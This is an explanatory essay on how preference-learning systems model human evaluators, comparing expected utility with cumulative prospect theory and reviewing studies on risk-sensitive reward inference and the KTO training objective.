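# Modelling human evaluators who depart from expected utility: preference learning, probability weighting and exploitability

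## Choice under risk and how machines learn from human judgements

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their comparisons or ratings. Developers use it when they cannot write the goal down. No one has a formula for a helpful answer or for considerate driving, but most people can say which of two answers, or two drives, they prefer. The people who give these judgements are called evaluators. The system uses their judgements to build a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the evaluator values it. Developers then train an AI system to collect as much reward as possible.

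A person's judgement is evidence about their values only given a theory of how values lead to choices. The usual theory, expected utility, comes from economics. Under it, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the largest total. Experiments since the 1950s have found many choices that expected utility cannot explain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the best-known alternative, prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones and feel losses more than gains. Some researchers now want to build prospect theory into systems that learn from people, while others think this would be a mistake.

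### From judgements to a reward function

The standard formula for paired comparisons dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an evaluator prefers option A to option B depends only on the gap between their values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(A) − V(B)]))

V(A) and V(B) are the values of the two options, and β is the noise parameter. At β = 0 the evaluator picks each option half the time. As β grows, the evaluator picks the higher-valued option more often. If A is worth one unit more than B, the evaluator picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

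*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers use the formula to train agents. The agent produces pairs of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what it did and what happened, and a person marks the better one of each pair. A neural network assigns a reward to every step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to maximise the joint probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives the recorded answers. The agent then learns by trial and error to earn a high total of these learned rewards, which is called reinforcement learning. The two phases alternate. The survey's version of the formula has no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. This alone doesn't restrict what the model can predict, since doubling every value and halving β leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

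Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, such as how someone drives to work, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. It too needs a rule that links values to choices. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the most common rule is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that choice). With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Both methods therefore assume that people aim for the option with the highest expected utility but make random errors, more often when the options are close in expected utility.

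### Where risk enters

Many comparisons involve no risk. An evaluator who reads two finished texts can see both outcomes. The same is true of two recordings of a robot crossing a room, because they show whether anything went wrong.

The comparison is different when people judge an action before it has played out. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, draw this contrast for robots that move among pedestrians. The same action, such as driving forward, can end in a clear passage, in a pedestrian stepping aside, or in a collision. Their simulation runs each of the robot's seven possible actions 50 times in every scene, and the simulated evaluator compares the resulting distributions of outcomes. To decide whether it prefers "forward" to "slow down", the evaluator has to weigh a probable gain in time against a small chance of hitting somebody.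 V(A) is then the value of a gamble, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not specify how to calculate it.

Agents' plans, and their advice for or against an operation, have the same structure. Suppose a software agent offers to move a database either overnight, with a 2% chance of losing records, or over a week, with no chance of losing any. When an evaluator approves one of the plans, the approval reflects both how bad they think losing records would be and how much weight they give to a 2% chance.

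We assumed the 2% for convenience. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, follows the economist Frank Knight in using the word "risk" only for cases where the chooser knows the probabilities, or finds it suitable to act as if she did. A European roulette player knows that each number comes up with probability 1/37. Someone who bets on a soccer match doesn't know the probabilities and faces what Knight called uncertainty. Most evaluators of plans and advice are closer to the soccer bettor. The theory that follows is easiest to state for known probabilities, but in practice an evaluator's choices also depend on how likely she thinks each outcome is.

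Risk also matters when evaluators compare only finished texts. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time, and B to reply C 73% of the time. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model spaces the three replies one unit apart, for instance at 2, 1 and 0. A system that maximises expected reward will then be indifferent between giving B every time and tossing a coin between A and C, although no evaluator gave a view on the coin toss. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general problem that developers fit the reward function to comparisons but use it to train an agent, and this mismatch may lead to worse behaviour than the comparisons would warrant.

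### Expected utility and its axioms

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. If lottery L gives outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ, and u(oᵢ) is the utility of that outcome, then its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

In preference learning, the reward function plays the role of u. Utility need not be proportional to money. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, a person will turn down some gambles that would pay more on average than a safer option, and economists call her risk-averse. Expected utility theory allows this, but it requires her to weight each outcome's utility by its probability, without distortion.

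Why should anyone choose by this sum? In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences obey a few axioms choose as if they were maximising expected utility, whatever goes on in their heads. The main axioms are these:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
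- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she ranks A at least as high as B, she also ranks "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p.

Stefánsson adds an axiom that textbooks often leave out, the reduction of compound lotteries, under which only the final probabilities matter. For example, a prize for getting three heads in a row with a fair coin is worth the same as that prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, because the chance of winning is one in eight either way.

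All of these axioms can be disputed. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires people to rank lotteries they will never face. As for continuity, many people say they would not accept any chance of death for £10, though Stefánsson observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note. Independence matters most here. The idea behind it is that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Under some further assumptions, a person who violates it can lose money through her own choices. Independence also gives expected utility its form, a sum in which each outcome's utility is weighted by its probability.

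Respecting stochastic dominance is a much weaker requirement. One lottery stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching each outcome level is at least as high, and higher for at least one level. A 25% chance of $4,000 dominates both a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Anyone who prefers more money to less has an obvious reason to take the dominant lottery, whatever their attitude to risk, and an expected-utility maximiser with that preference always does. But dominance leaves most pairs unranked, such as a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, because the smaller prize comes with the better odds.

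### The common-ratio problem

That last pair belongs to a famous experiment. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people what they would choose in a series of hypothetical decisions. Two of them went as follows. (The amounts were in Israeli pounds, but the currency plays no part in the argument.)

| Decision | Smaller prize, better odds | Share choosing it | Larger prize, worse odds | Share choosing it |
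|---|---|---|---|---|
| High odds | $3,000 for sure | 80% | 80% chance of $4,000 | 20% |
| Low odds | 25% chance of $3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of $4,000 | 65% |

Taking the sure $3,000 is no mistake under expected utility theory, even though the gamble pays $3,200 on average. Somebody whose utility is the square root of the money gets 54.8 from the sure sum and 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6 from the gamble. What the theory rules out is the combination of the two majority choices. Set the utility of nothing to zero, which is allowed because only differences in utility matter. Then the majority choice at high odds requires

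u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and the majority choice at low odds requires

0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000)

Multiplying the low-odds condition by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which is the opposite of the other condition, so no utility function satisfies both.

This pattern of choices violates the independence axiom. Each low-odds option amounts to a 25% chance of playing the corresponding high-odds option and a 75% chance of nothing, so certainty becomes 25% and 80% becomes 20%. Both chances shrink by the same ratio, which is why this is called the common ratio problem. Somebody who obeys independence and cares only about the final probabilities must choose the same way both times.

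A system that fits a Bradley–Terry model would treat this reversal as noise, but random error in that model can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it. Under expected utility, the value gap at low odds has the same sign as the gap at high odds and is a quarter of its size. An 80% majority for the sure $3,000 means that β times the gap is 1.39. A quarter of that is 0.35, which corresponds to a 59% majority for the 25% chance of $3,000. The observed share was 35%. Letting respondents differ in their utilities and noisiness lowers the predicted share only to about 56%.

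Group shares do not show how many individuals reversed, although if the same people answered both questions the figure must be at least 45%, the least possible overlap of 80% and 65%. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, counted individuals in a related test, a questionnaire given to 156 money managers at a workshop. The bets depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In one version the choice was between $25,000 for certain and a bet that paid $25,000 if the index gained less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it gained 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it gained more. Of the managers, 68% took the sure money. The other version was the same except that neither option paid anything if the index gained less than 30 points or fell. Since this removed the same payment from both options, independence requires the same choice as before, yet 77% now took the bet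 on $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers switched from the sure money to the bet.

### The formulas of cumulative prospect theory

Prospect theory differs from expected utility theory in two ways. It defines outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point rather than as final states of wealth, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. Most machine learning researchers who use prospect theory use the 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory.

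Let x be the gain or loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost counts slightly less than the one before. The loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 means that losing $100 hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $100 pleases. In a direct test, subjects accepted an even-odds bet only if the possible gain was about twice the possible loss.

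Whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss depends on the reference point. A $50 payment is a gain to someone who expected nothing and a loss to someone who expected $80. Tversky and Kahneman concede that they have no formal theory of how people set the reference point, so modellers specify it themselves. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, for example, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulate games between AI agents and people. They write the reference point into the value function as a separate quantity, r, and try several ways of computing it.

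The weighting function turns a probability p into a weight w(p), with one exponent for gains and another for losses:

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

w⁻(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Impossibility keeps the weight 0 and certainty keeps the weight 1. In between, the formulas give these values:

| Probability | Weight for gains | Weight for losses |
|---|---|---|
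| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 0.20 | 0.261 | 0.257 |
| 0.25 | 0.291 | 0.294 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 0.80 | 0.607 | 0.669 |
| 0.95 | 0.793 | 0.850 |

The probability weighting curve is steep near both ends and flatter in the middle, so a change from 95% to 100% counts for far more than one from 50% to 55%.

These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and lists of sure amounts, from which Tversky and Kahneman worked out the sum the student considered equal in value to each gamble. The median sum was $14 for a 5% chance of $100 and $78 for a 95% chance. The students thus valued the long shot above its expected value and the near-certainty below it. With losses the pattern reversed. The students gambled to avoid a probable loss and would pay more than the expected loss to avoid an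 improbable one. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Their answers were noisy, however, and the correlation between their valuations of the same gamble in different sessions averaged only 0.55.

Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. They write that people may greatly overweight chances closer to zero or ignore them altogether. This gap matters to anyone concerned with accidents. For a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision, the formula for losses gives a weight about 17 times the probability, but the students' choices provide no evidence for that figure. Researchers also use other curves with the same general shape. Tung and colleagues use one from the economist Drazen Prelec, so their weights differ from those in the table.

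The simplest way to turn w into decision weights is to replace each probability pᵢ by w(pᵢ), but this can violate stochastic dominance. Take a lottery with ten equally likely prizes of $90, $91 and so on up to $99. Each prize has probability 0.10 and gets the weight 0.186, so the weights add up to 1.86. If value is simply the amount of money, the lottery is valued at $176. A person who chose this way would turn down a sure $100 for a lottery that cannot pay more than $99. The 1979 theory rules out such choices only by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before evaluating the rest.

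The repair, which the economist John Quiggin published in 1982, is to weight ranks. For a gain, the decision weight is

π = w⁺(chance of doing at least this well) − w⁺(chance of doing strictly better)

and for a loss it is

π = w⁻(chance of doing at least this badly) − w⁻(chance of doing strictly worse)

The value of the whole lottery is the sum of π × v(x) over all its outcomes. In a lottery with only gains the weights now add up to 1, so the lottery over the ten prizes above is worth between $90 and $99, as it should be. Rank-dependent weights never give a dominated lottery a higher value than the one that dominates it. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that the cumulative theory therefore cannot explain why people sometimes pick dominated options when the dominance is hard to spot.

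They illustrate the rule with a die. On an even number you receive that many dollars, and on an odd number you pay that many. The $6 prize gets the weight w⁺(1/6) = 0.239, the $4 prize gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6) = 0.097, and the $2 prize gets w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3) = 0.085. The three prizes are equally likely, but the largest gets more weight than the other two together. The weights for the losses are 0.231 for paying $5, 0.119 for paying $3 and 0.105 for paying $1. The game pays 50 cents on average. With the median parameters, its value is 1.64 for the gains minus 3.08 for the losses, or −1.44, so the typical student would decline to play. The refusal comes from loss aversion and not from the weights, because without the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 the total would be 0.27.

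### The reversal worked out

The common-ratio problem has no losses, and each option has a single prize, so the rank rule reduces to multiplying the value of the prize by w⁺(p). Setting value equal to the amount of money isolates the effect of the weights.

- At high odds, the sure $3,000 is worth 3,000, and the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.607 × 4,000 = 2,430.
- At low odds, the 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.291 × 3,000 = 872, and the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.261 × 4,000 = 1,043.

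The theory picks the sure money at high odds and the larger prize at low odds, as the majority did. It does so because of the shape of the weighting curve. Going from certainty to 80% cuts the weight by 39%, while going from 25% to 20%, the same proportional drop in probability, cuts it by only 10%. The exact value function matters little, since any function under which $3,000 is worth between 61% and 90% as much as $4,000 yields the reversal. With the exponent 0.88, the figure is 78%. Expected utility cannot produce the reversal, because the figure would have to be both above and below 80%.

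A learner can put these values into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of expected utilities. If β is set so that 80% choose the sure $3,000, the model predicts that 40% will choose the 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility predicted 59%, and the observed share was 35%. The fit is respectable given that Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weights thirteen years later, from other people and with prizes of at most $400. But prospect theory was designed partly to explain the common-ratio problem, so a good fit here is weak evidence for the theory elsewhere, and later experiments cast doubt on it.

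## The case for modelling evaluators with probability weighting

Researchers who want to build prospect theory into a learner worry that a wrong model of choice will distort the learned reward function. They need not believe that the theory is right in every detail. A learner that assumes expected utility takes the probabilities as given, so apart from the noise parameter it can adjust only the values of outcomes. If an evaluator gives a small chance of disaster more weight than its probability warrants, the learner can match her choices only by recording the disaster as worse than she thinks it is. Tung and colleagues call this a structural error, because the learned reward mixes up what people value with how they treat uncertainty.

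### How a distorted chance becomes a distorted value

Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route or a fast one. The fast route saves one unit of time but has a 1% chance of a collision, and an evaluator is indifferent between the two routes. How bad does she think a collision is?

For simplicity, we assume that value is linear, count the time saved separately from the collision, and treat any loss aversion as part of the collision's disutility. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for losses gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.040. Because she is indifferent, 0.040 × disutility = 1, so a collision has a disutility of 25 units for her. A learner that assumes expected utility solves 0.01 × disutility = 1 and infers a disutility of 100 units.

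Both figures fit the answer she gave, but they predict different choices elsewhere. At a 50% chance of collision the weight is 0.454, so she would take the fast route for any saving above about 11 units. The expected-utility learner predicts that she will require a saving of 50 units. The table extends the comparison to other probabilities.

| Chance of collision | Saving she requires | Saving the expected-utility learner predicts | Expected cost if a collision costs 25 |
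|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 11 | 50 | 12.5 |

The learner overstates her caution when the chance of a collision is above 1% and understates it when the chance is below 1%, so scaling the collision cost up or down cannot correct the predictions. The inferred cost also depends on which questions the developer asked. Questions about 10% chances would have led the same learner to infer a cost of about 43, and questions about even odds a cost of about 23. A mixture of questions would produce a cost in between that fits none of them well.

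The last column shows what she would require if she weighted each chance by its actual size. At 1%, she asks for four times that much. If her extra caution is a mistake, a robot that learned the cost of 25 and applied the real odds would serve her better than one that copied her choices. If the caution is part of what she wants, the robot should copy it. Probability weighting describes her choices equally well in both cases, and the experiments below differ in which case they assume.

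These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not measure anyone's attitude to collisions. Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonable fit for probabilities from 5% to 95%, and a 1% chance is outside that range.

### Simulated evaluators among pedestrians

Tung and colleagues tested the idea on their simulated robot, which has to cross corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces full of pedestrians. They describe each outcome by five features: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far the robot made pedestrians deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness of the path and number of collisions. The reward function gives each feature a weight. If φ(oᵢ) stands for the features of outcome oᵢ and θ for the weights, the two ways of valuing an action A are

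V_EU(A) = Σ pᵢ × [θ · φ(oᵢ)]

V_CPT(A) = Σ πᵢ × v(θ · φ(oᵢ) − r)

Here θ · φ(oᵢ) is the weighted sum of the features, r is the reference point, and v and πᵢ are the value function and decision weights of cumulative prospect theory. Either value can go into the Bradley–Terry formula.

All the evaluators were computer programs with the same true weights θ. Some chose by expected utility and others by cumulative prospect theory, with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or stronger ones, including a loss aversion of 3 and weighting exponents of 0.5. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the resulting comparisons. The expected-utility learner estimated only the feature weights, while the prospect-theory learner estimated them together with the theory's parameters.

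Each learner did best on its own kind of evaluator. With prospect-theory evaluators, the prospect-theory learner improved steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's error stayed higher, so more data did not make up for the wrong choice rule. With expected-utility evaluators, the prospect-theory learner did worse, even though its model contains expected utility as a special case. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the extra parameters, which make learning less efficient.

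They call the evidence preliminary and leave tests with human subjects to future work. The simulated evaluators chose by the same formula that the winning learner was fitting, and real people cannot be relied on to do that. The comparison also does not isolate probability weighting. The expected-utility learner had to treat utility as linear in the features, although the theory allows curved utility. The prospect-theory evaluators departed from that linear model through curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting at once. A third learner, with prospect theory's value function and undistorted probabilities, would have shown how much the weighting contributed.

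The simulation is also too coarse to estimate the probability of the rare but serious collisions that motivate Tung and colleagues' work. They estimate each action's outcomes from 50 runs, so the smallest nonzero probability they can obtain is 2%. A collision with a true probability of one in 1,000 would appear in about 5% of such batches, where its probability would be estimated as 2%. In the other batches, the estimate would be zero.

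A deeper problem is that the scoring includes the evaluator's distortions. Tung and colleagues measure action regret, the value lost when the learned model picks the action instead of the simulated evaluator's own model, and that value reflects the evaluator's distorted judgement. Suppose a robot knows that the penalty for a collision is exactly 25 units and weighs it by its true probability. At a 1% chance of collision, the robot takes the fast route for any saving above 0.25 units, while the evaluator requires a saving of a full unit. For savings in between, the score would count the robot's choice as an error, although its reward function is perfect. Low regret therefore shows that the prospect-theory learner predicts choices well in new scenes, but it does not show that the learner found the true weights θ. Whether choice data can ever separate values from distorted judgement is a separate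 question.

An older experiment, in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020), did compare learned rewards with true ones. Two simulated people leave a room by different doors and try not to collide. Each evaluates moves using cumulative prospect theory and thinks only one or two steps deep about what the other will do. From 100 pairs of paths, the learner estimated 25 reward values for each person, along with the exponent of the weighting curve. The correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.87 for one person and 0.89 for the other. With a standard method that assumes undistorted probabilities, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.46.

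That is better evidence about values than a regret score. But the standard method also ignored the limits on the two people's reasoning and treated the other person's path as known in advance, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The experiment also had no losses, because Tian and colleagues' convergence proof required all rewards to be positive.

### What a wrong model of choice can cost

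Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a wrong choice model can do much more harm than making the learned reward a little less precise, which developers could reasonably ignore. They too used simulated people, because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. Researchers who infer it from behaviour must assume some theory of that person's biases, and if the theory is wrong, the experiment will not reveal it.

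Chan and colleagues ran their main test on small random decision problems. Each had ten states with two possible actions, and each action led to one of two next states with random probabilities. A rational planner picks the action with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They altered one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational planner. For example, a myopic planner looks only a few steps ahead, and an optimist inflates the chances of good outcomes. A learner then watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes's rule to assign probabilities to 64 possible reward functions.

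The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that gives all 64 candidates the same probability scores 4.2. One that becomes confident in a wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of one in 1,000 scores 6.9.

When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality for people who had some other bias, its inferences were sometimes worse than its starting beliefs. In one example, set on a small grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she does not look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. The learner assumes that she saw both, and infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one. Seeing her take the same path again would strengthen this mistake. Since the Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, the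 finding is also relevant to the default assumption in preference learning.

Chan and colleagues also give proponents an answer to the worry that no published set of parameters will fit every evaluator. In many of their tests, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even modelling one kind of short-sightedness as another was useful. These results are encouraging for approximate models, but each simulated person had a single bias, and the learner knew which family it came from, or at least a close relative. Real evaluators may combine several biases that nobody has listed.

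Biased behaviour can carry more information about rewards than rational behaviour. In a simulated merging task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward she had, so watching her gave the learner only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, so watching her gave the learner 0.70 units.

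In the random decision problems, seven of the eight departures made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour at some setting. The exception, modelled on prospect theory, did not do so at any setting. It compresses large rewards logarithmically and multiplies losses by a loss-aversion factor, but it leaves probabilities unchanged, so a person with this bias behaves exactly like a rational person with different rewards.

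The departures that altered probabilities made behaviour more informative. Optimism helped most, followed by a rule that raises every probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. Chan and colleagues call this rule the illusion of control, because a large n makes the most likely outcome seem certain. When n is below 1, the rule inflates small chances at the expense of large ones, much as probability weighting does. At the best setting they tried, n = 0.1, a person facing a 10% chance and a 90% chance would treat the smaller one as about 45%, a far stronger distortion than any Tversky and Kahneman measured.

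So the study by Chan and colleagues gives some support for modelling distorted probabilities, but none for the idea that prospect theory's value function makes people's preferences easier to infer. They note, however, that a learner needs a precise model of the person's irrationality to benefit from the extra information.

### Measuring the distortion with questions

Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose obtaining a precise model of the evaluator from a series of questions, each a choice between two options. One of their applications is automated investment advice, where a client chooses between portfolios.

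A distortion function h describes a client's attitude to risk by converting t, the chance of losing at least a given amount, into a weight h(t). This generalises the rank-dependent idea from cumulative prospect theory. If h(t) = t, the client judges a portfolio by its average loss. If h rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.1 and then stays at 1, she judges it by the average of the worst 10% of its outcomes.

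The model does not distort money, so a loss of ten units always counts as twice a loss of five. h therefore captures all of the client's attitude to risk, and the learner knows the value of every outcome before it asks any questions. This makes the task much easier than the robot's, where the learner knows neither how bad a collision is nor how much weight its probability gets. Liu and colleagues prove that unless one distortion function is a multiple of another, the two rank some pair of lotteries in opposite orders, so a question about that pair can tell them apart.

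The procedure works as follows:

1. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate functions and gives each the same probability.
2. It takes the two most probable candidates and asks the question on which they disagree most strongly. In a small share of rounds, 1% in the simulations, it picks the two candidates at random.
3. After the client answers, it multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with her by 0.55 and that of every other candidate by 0.45, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.
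4. It stops when the leading probability settles down, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The update is deliberately cautious. An answer that fits one candidate and not another multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 1.22, so one careless reply has little effect. If the client follows her true function 60% of the time, then over 100 questions that separate it from a rival, she gives about 20 more answers for it than against it, which raises the odds to about 55 to 1. If she follows it 90% of the time, 25 questions produce the same odds. In the simulations, the learner could roughly identify the true function after about 100 rounds, even when the client followed it only 60% of the time.

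Liu and colleagues also prove that the probability assigned to the client's true function converges to 1, exponentially fast in the long run. They assume that the true function is on the list and that no candidate function gives the two options in any question equal value. They also assume that, on every question, the client's probability of choosing the option her true function favours exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin.

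The last assumption allows for tiredness and random slips but excludes systematic mistakes. The sample question presents two portfolios, each with losses at eleven levels of cumulative probability. A person who habitually looks only at the worst figure would be using a different rule from the one she would endorse on reflection, and the learner would record the rule she used. No human clients took part, so nobody knows how people handle such questions.

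The theorem also provides little evidence that the method is fast. Its proof uses only the progress made in the rare rounds when the learner picks the right pair of candidates at random. Under the simulations' settings, with ten candidates and a client who is right 90% of the time, the bound at 95% confidence becomes informative only after more than ten billion questions. The evidence that the method is fast enough to use therefore comes from the simulations.

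In some of these simulations, the true function was not on the list, and the learner converged on a similar one. When a client cared about the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, the learner assigned a probability close to 1 to her caring about the average of the worst 10%. Liu and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness, and the similar function would be good enough for many purposes. But it also means that a probability close to 1 is no evidence that the list contains the true function. The missing functions in these tests resembled others on the list, so a client who judges losses from a shifting reference point would be a harder case.

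In the second half of their framework, after measuring the client's distortion, Liu and colleagues treat it as her goal and train an investment policy to minimise risk as her distortion function defines it. Chan and colleagues treat the distortion as an obstacle that the learner has to model to find the rewards behind it. These aims can require opposite actions from the same fitted curve, as the last column of the collision table showed.

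Treating every distortion as a goal gives odd results in extreme cases. One candidate on Liu and colleagues' list ranks portfolios by the gap between their best and worst outcomes. A client who followed it strictly would prefer a certain loss of 100 to an even chance of losing nothing or losing 1, because the certain loss has no gap.

### Data from human drivers and reaching movements

Work on risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, which infers attitudes to risk from behaviour, predates these proposals by several years. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) gave their simulated decision-makers a reference point and a value function like those in prospect theory. They tried the method on a grid world and on a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes, which used prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company. Their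 way of valuing gambles could represent distorted probabilities only when there were two possible events.

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) asked ten people in a driving simulator to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car randomly carried on, accelerated or braked (30% probability each), or changed lanes (10%).

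Singh and colleagues assumed that a driver has a set of probability distributions in mind and judges each manoeuvre by its highest expected cost under any of them. They used this model instead of prospect theory. From one minute of driving, their learner estimated this set and the weights the driver gave to goals such as keeping close. They then compared its predictions for another minute with those of a learner that assumed drivers minimise expected cost at the true probabilities.

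The risk-sensitive learner predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, reducing error by 2.6% to 22.0%, with an average of 10.6%. The improvement was largest for the most cautious drivers. Neither learner had trained on the driving it predicted, so extra flexibility alone does not explain the improvement. This is evidence that a model with distorted probabilities can predict human behaviour better than one without.

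The learned weights support the proponents' account less clearly. One cautious participant resembles the evaluator in the collision example. The risk-neutral learner gave her aversion to getting too close to the lead car a weight of 0.19, while the risk-sensitive learner gave it only 0.07, so the risk-neutral learner seems to have recorded her caution about chances as a stronger value. But for the participant with the largest gain in prediction, the risk-neutral learner gave the lower weight, 0.05 compared with 0.09. Nobody knows either driver's true weights. Singh and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that adjusting the cost weights alone cannot reproduce such varied attitudes to risk.

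The experiment also cannot distinguish distorted weighting from mistaken belief. Singh and colleagues described the four manoeuvres to the participants but did not give them the probabilities. In the fitted model, the most cautious driver treated the 30% chance of braking as somewhere between 50% and 85%. He may have overweighted a 30% chance, or he may have thought, after a couple of minutes on the simulator, that the lead car braked more often than it did. Accurate information would correct a mistaken belief but might not reduce overweighting.

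There are few recent experiments with people. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which participants reached for a target while physically connected to a robot. The robot either helped or disturbed the movement, with probabilities ranging from 10% to 90%. One group of participants adjusted their force to the probability of a disturbance, while another braced against it regardless of the probability. Lin and colleagues conclude that robot controllers need more interpretable models of behaviour, such as cumulative prospect theory.

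Expected utility maximisation can explain the second group's behaviour without probability weighting. Suppose the effort of bracing has a disutility of one unit for a participant, and the disturbance it prevents has a disutility of more than ten. At a 10% chance, the expected harm already exceeds the effort, so a participant who maximises expected utility would brace at every probability in the study. The participants who did adjust would provide better evidence for probability weighting if their force changed more between 10% and 20% than between 40% and 50%.

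## Prospect theory in the training objectives of language models

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) and related methods use formulas from prospect theory to shape the loss, the number that a language model is trained to minimize. Unlike the learners in the previous section, they do not estimate how a person weighs risky outcomes.

### How KTO works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts these probabilities to fit recorded preferences between two replies to the same prompt, without learning a separate reward function. Instead of comparisons, KTO needs only a good or bad label for each reply, which is easier to collect.

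Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use two copies of a model. One learns, and the other stays fixed as a reference. The loss for a reply y to a prompt x takes four steps:

1. The "outcome" is r = log[π_new(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where the two π's are the probabilities that the new and reference models give the reply. It is positive if the new model is more likely to produce the reply, and it takes the place of dollars in prospect theory.
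2. The reference point z₀ is the divergence between the two models, meaning the average of r over the new model's own replies. Since generating replies is slow, KTO estimates z₀ by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch, and replaces a negative estimate with zero.
3. The value is v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good reply and v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one. Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model.
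4. The loss is λ_D − v for a good reply and λ_U − v for a bad one, averaged over the data.

In this formula, β sets how quickly the value levels off. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the logistic curve because Tversky and Kahneman's power function made training numerically unstable.

Suppose z₀ = 2, with the default settings λ_D = λ_U = 1 and β = 0.1. A good reply with r = 12 has a value of σ(1) = 0.73 and a loss of 0.27. If the reply is 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, r = 12 means the new model makes each token about 6% more likely on average. A bad reply with r = 7 has also become more likely, and it has a value of σ(−0.5) = 0.38 and a loss of 0.62. Training raises the probability of the good reply and lowers that of the bad one.

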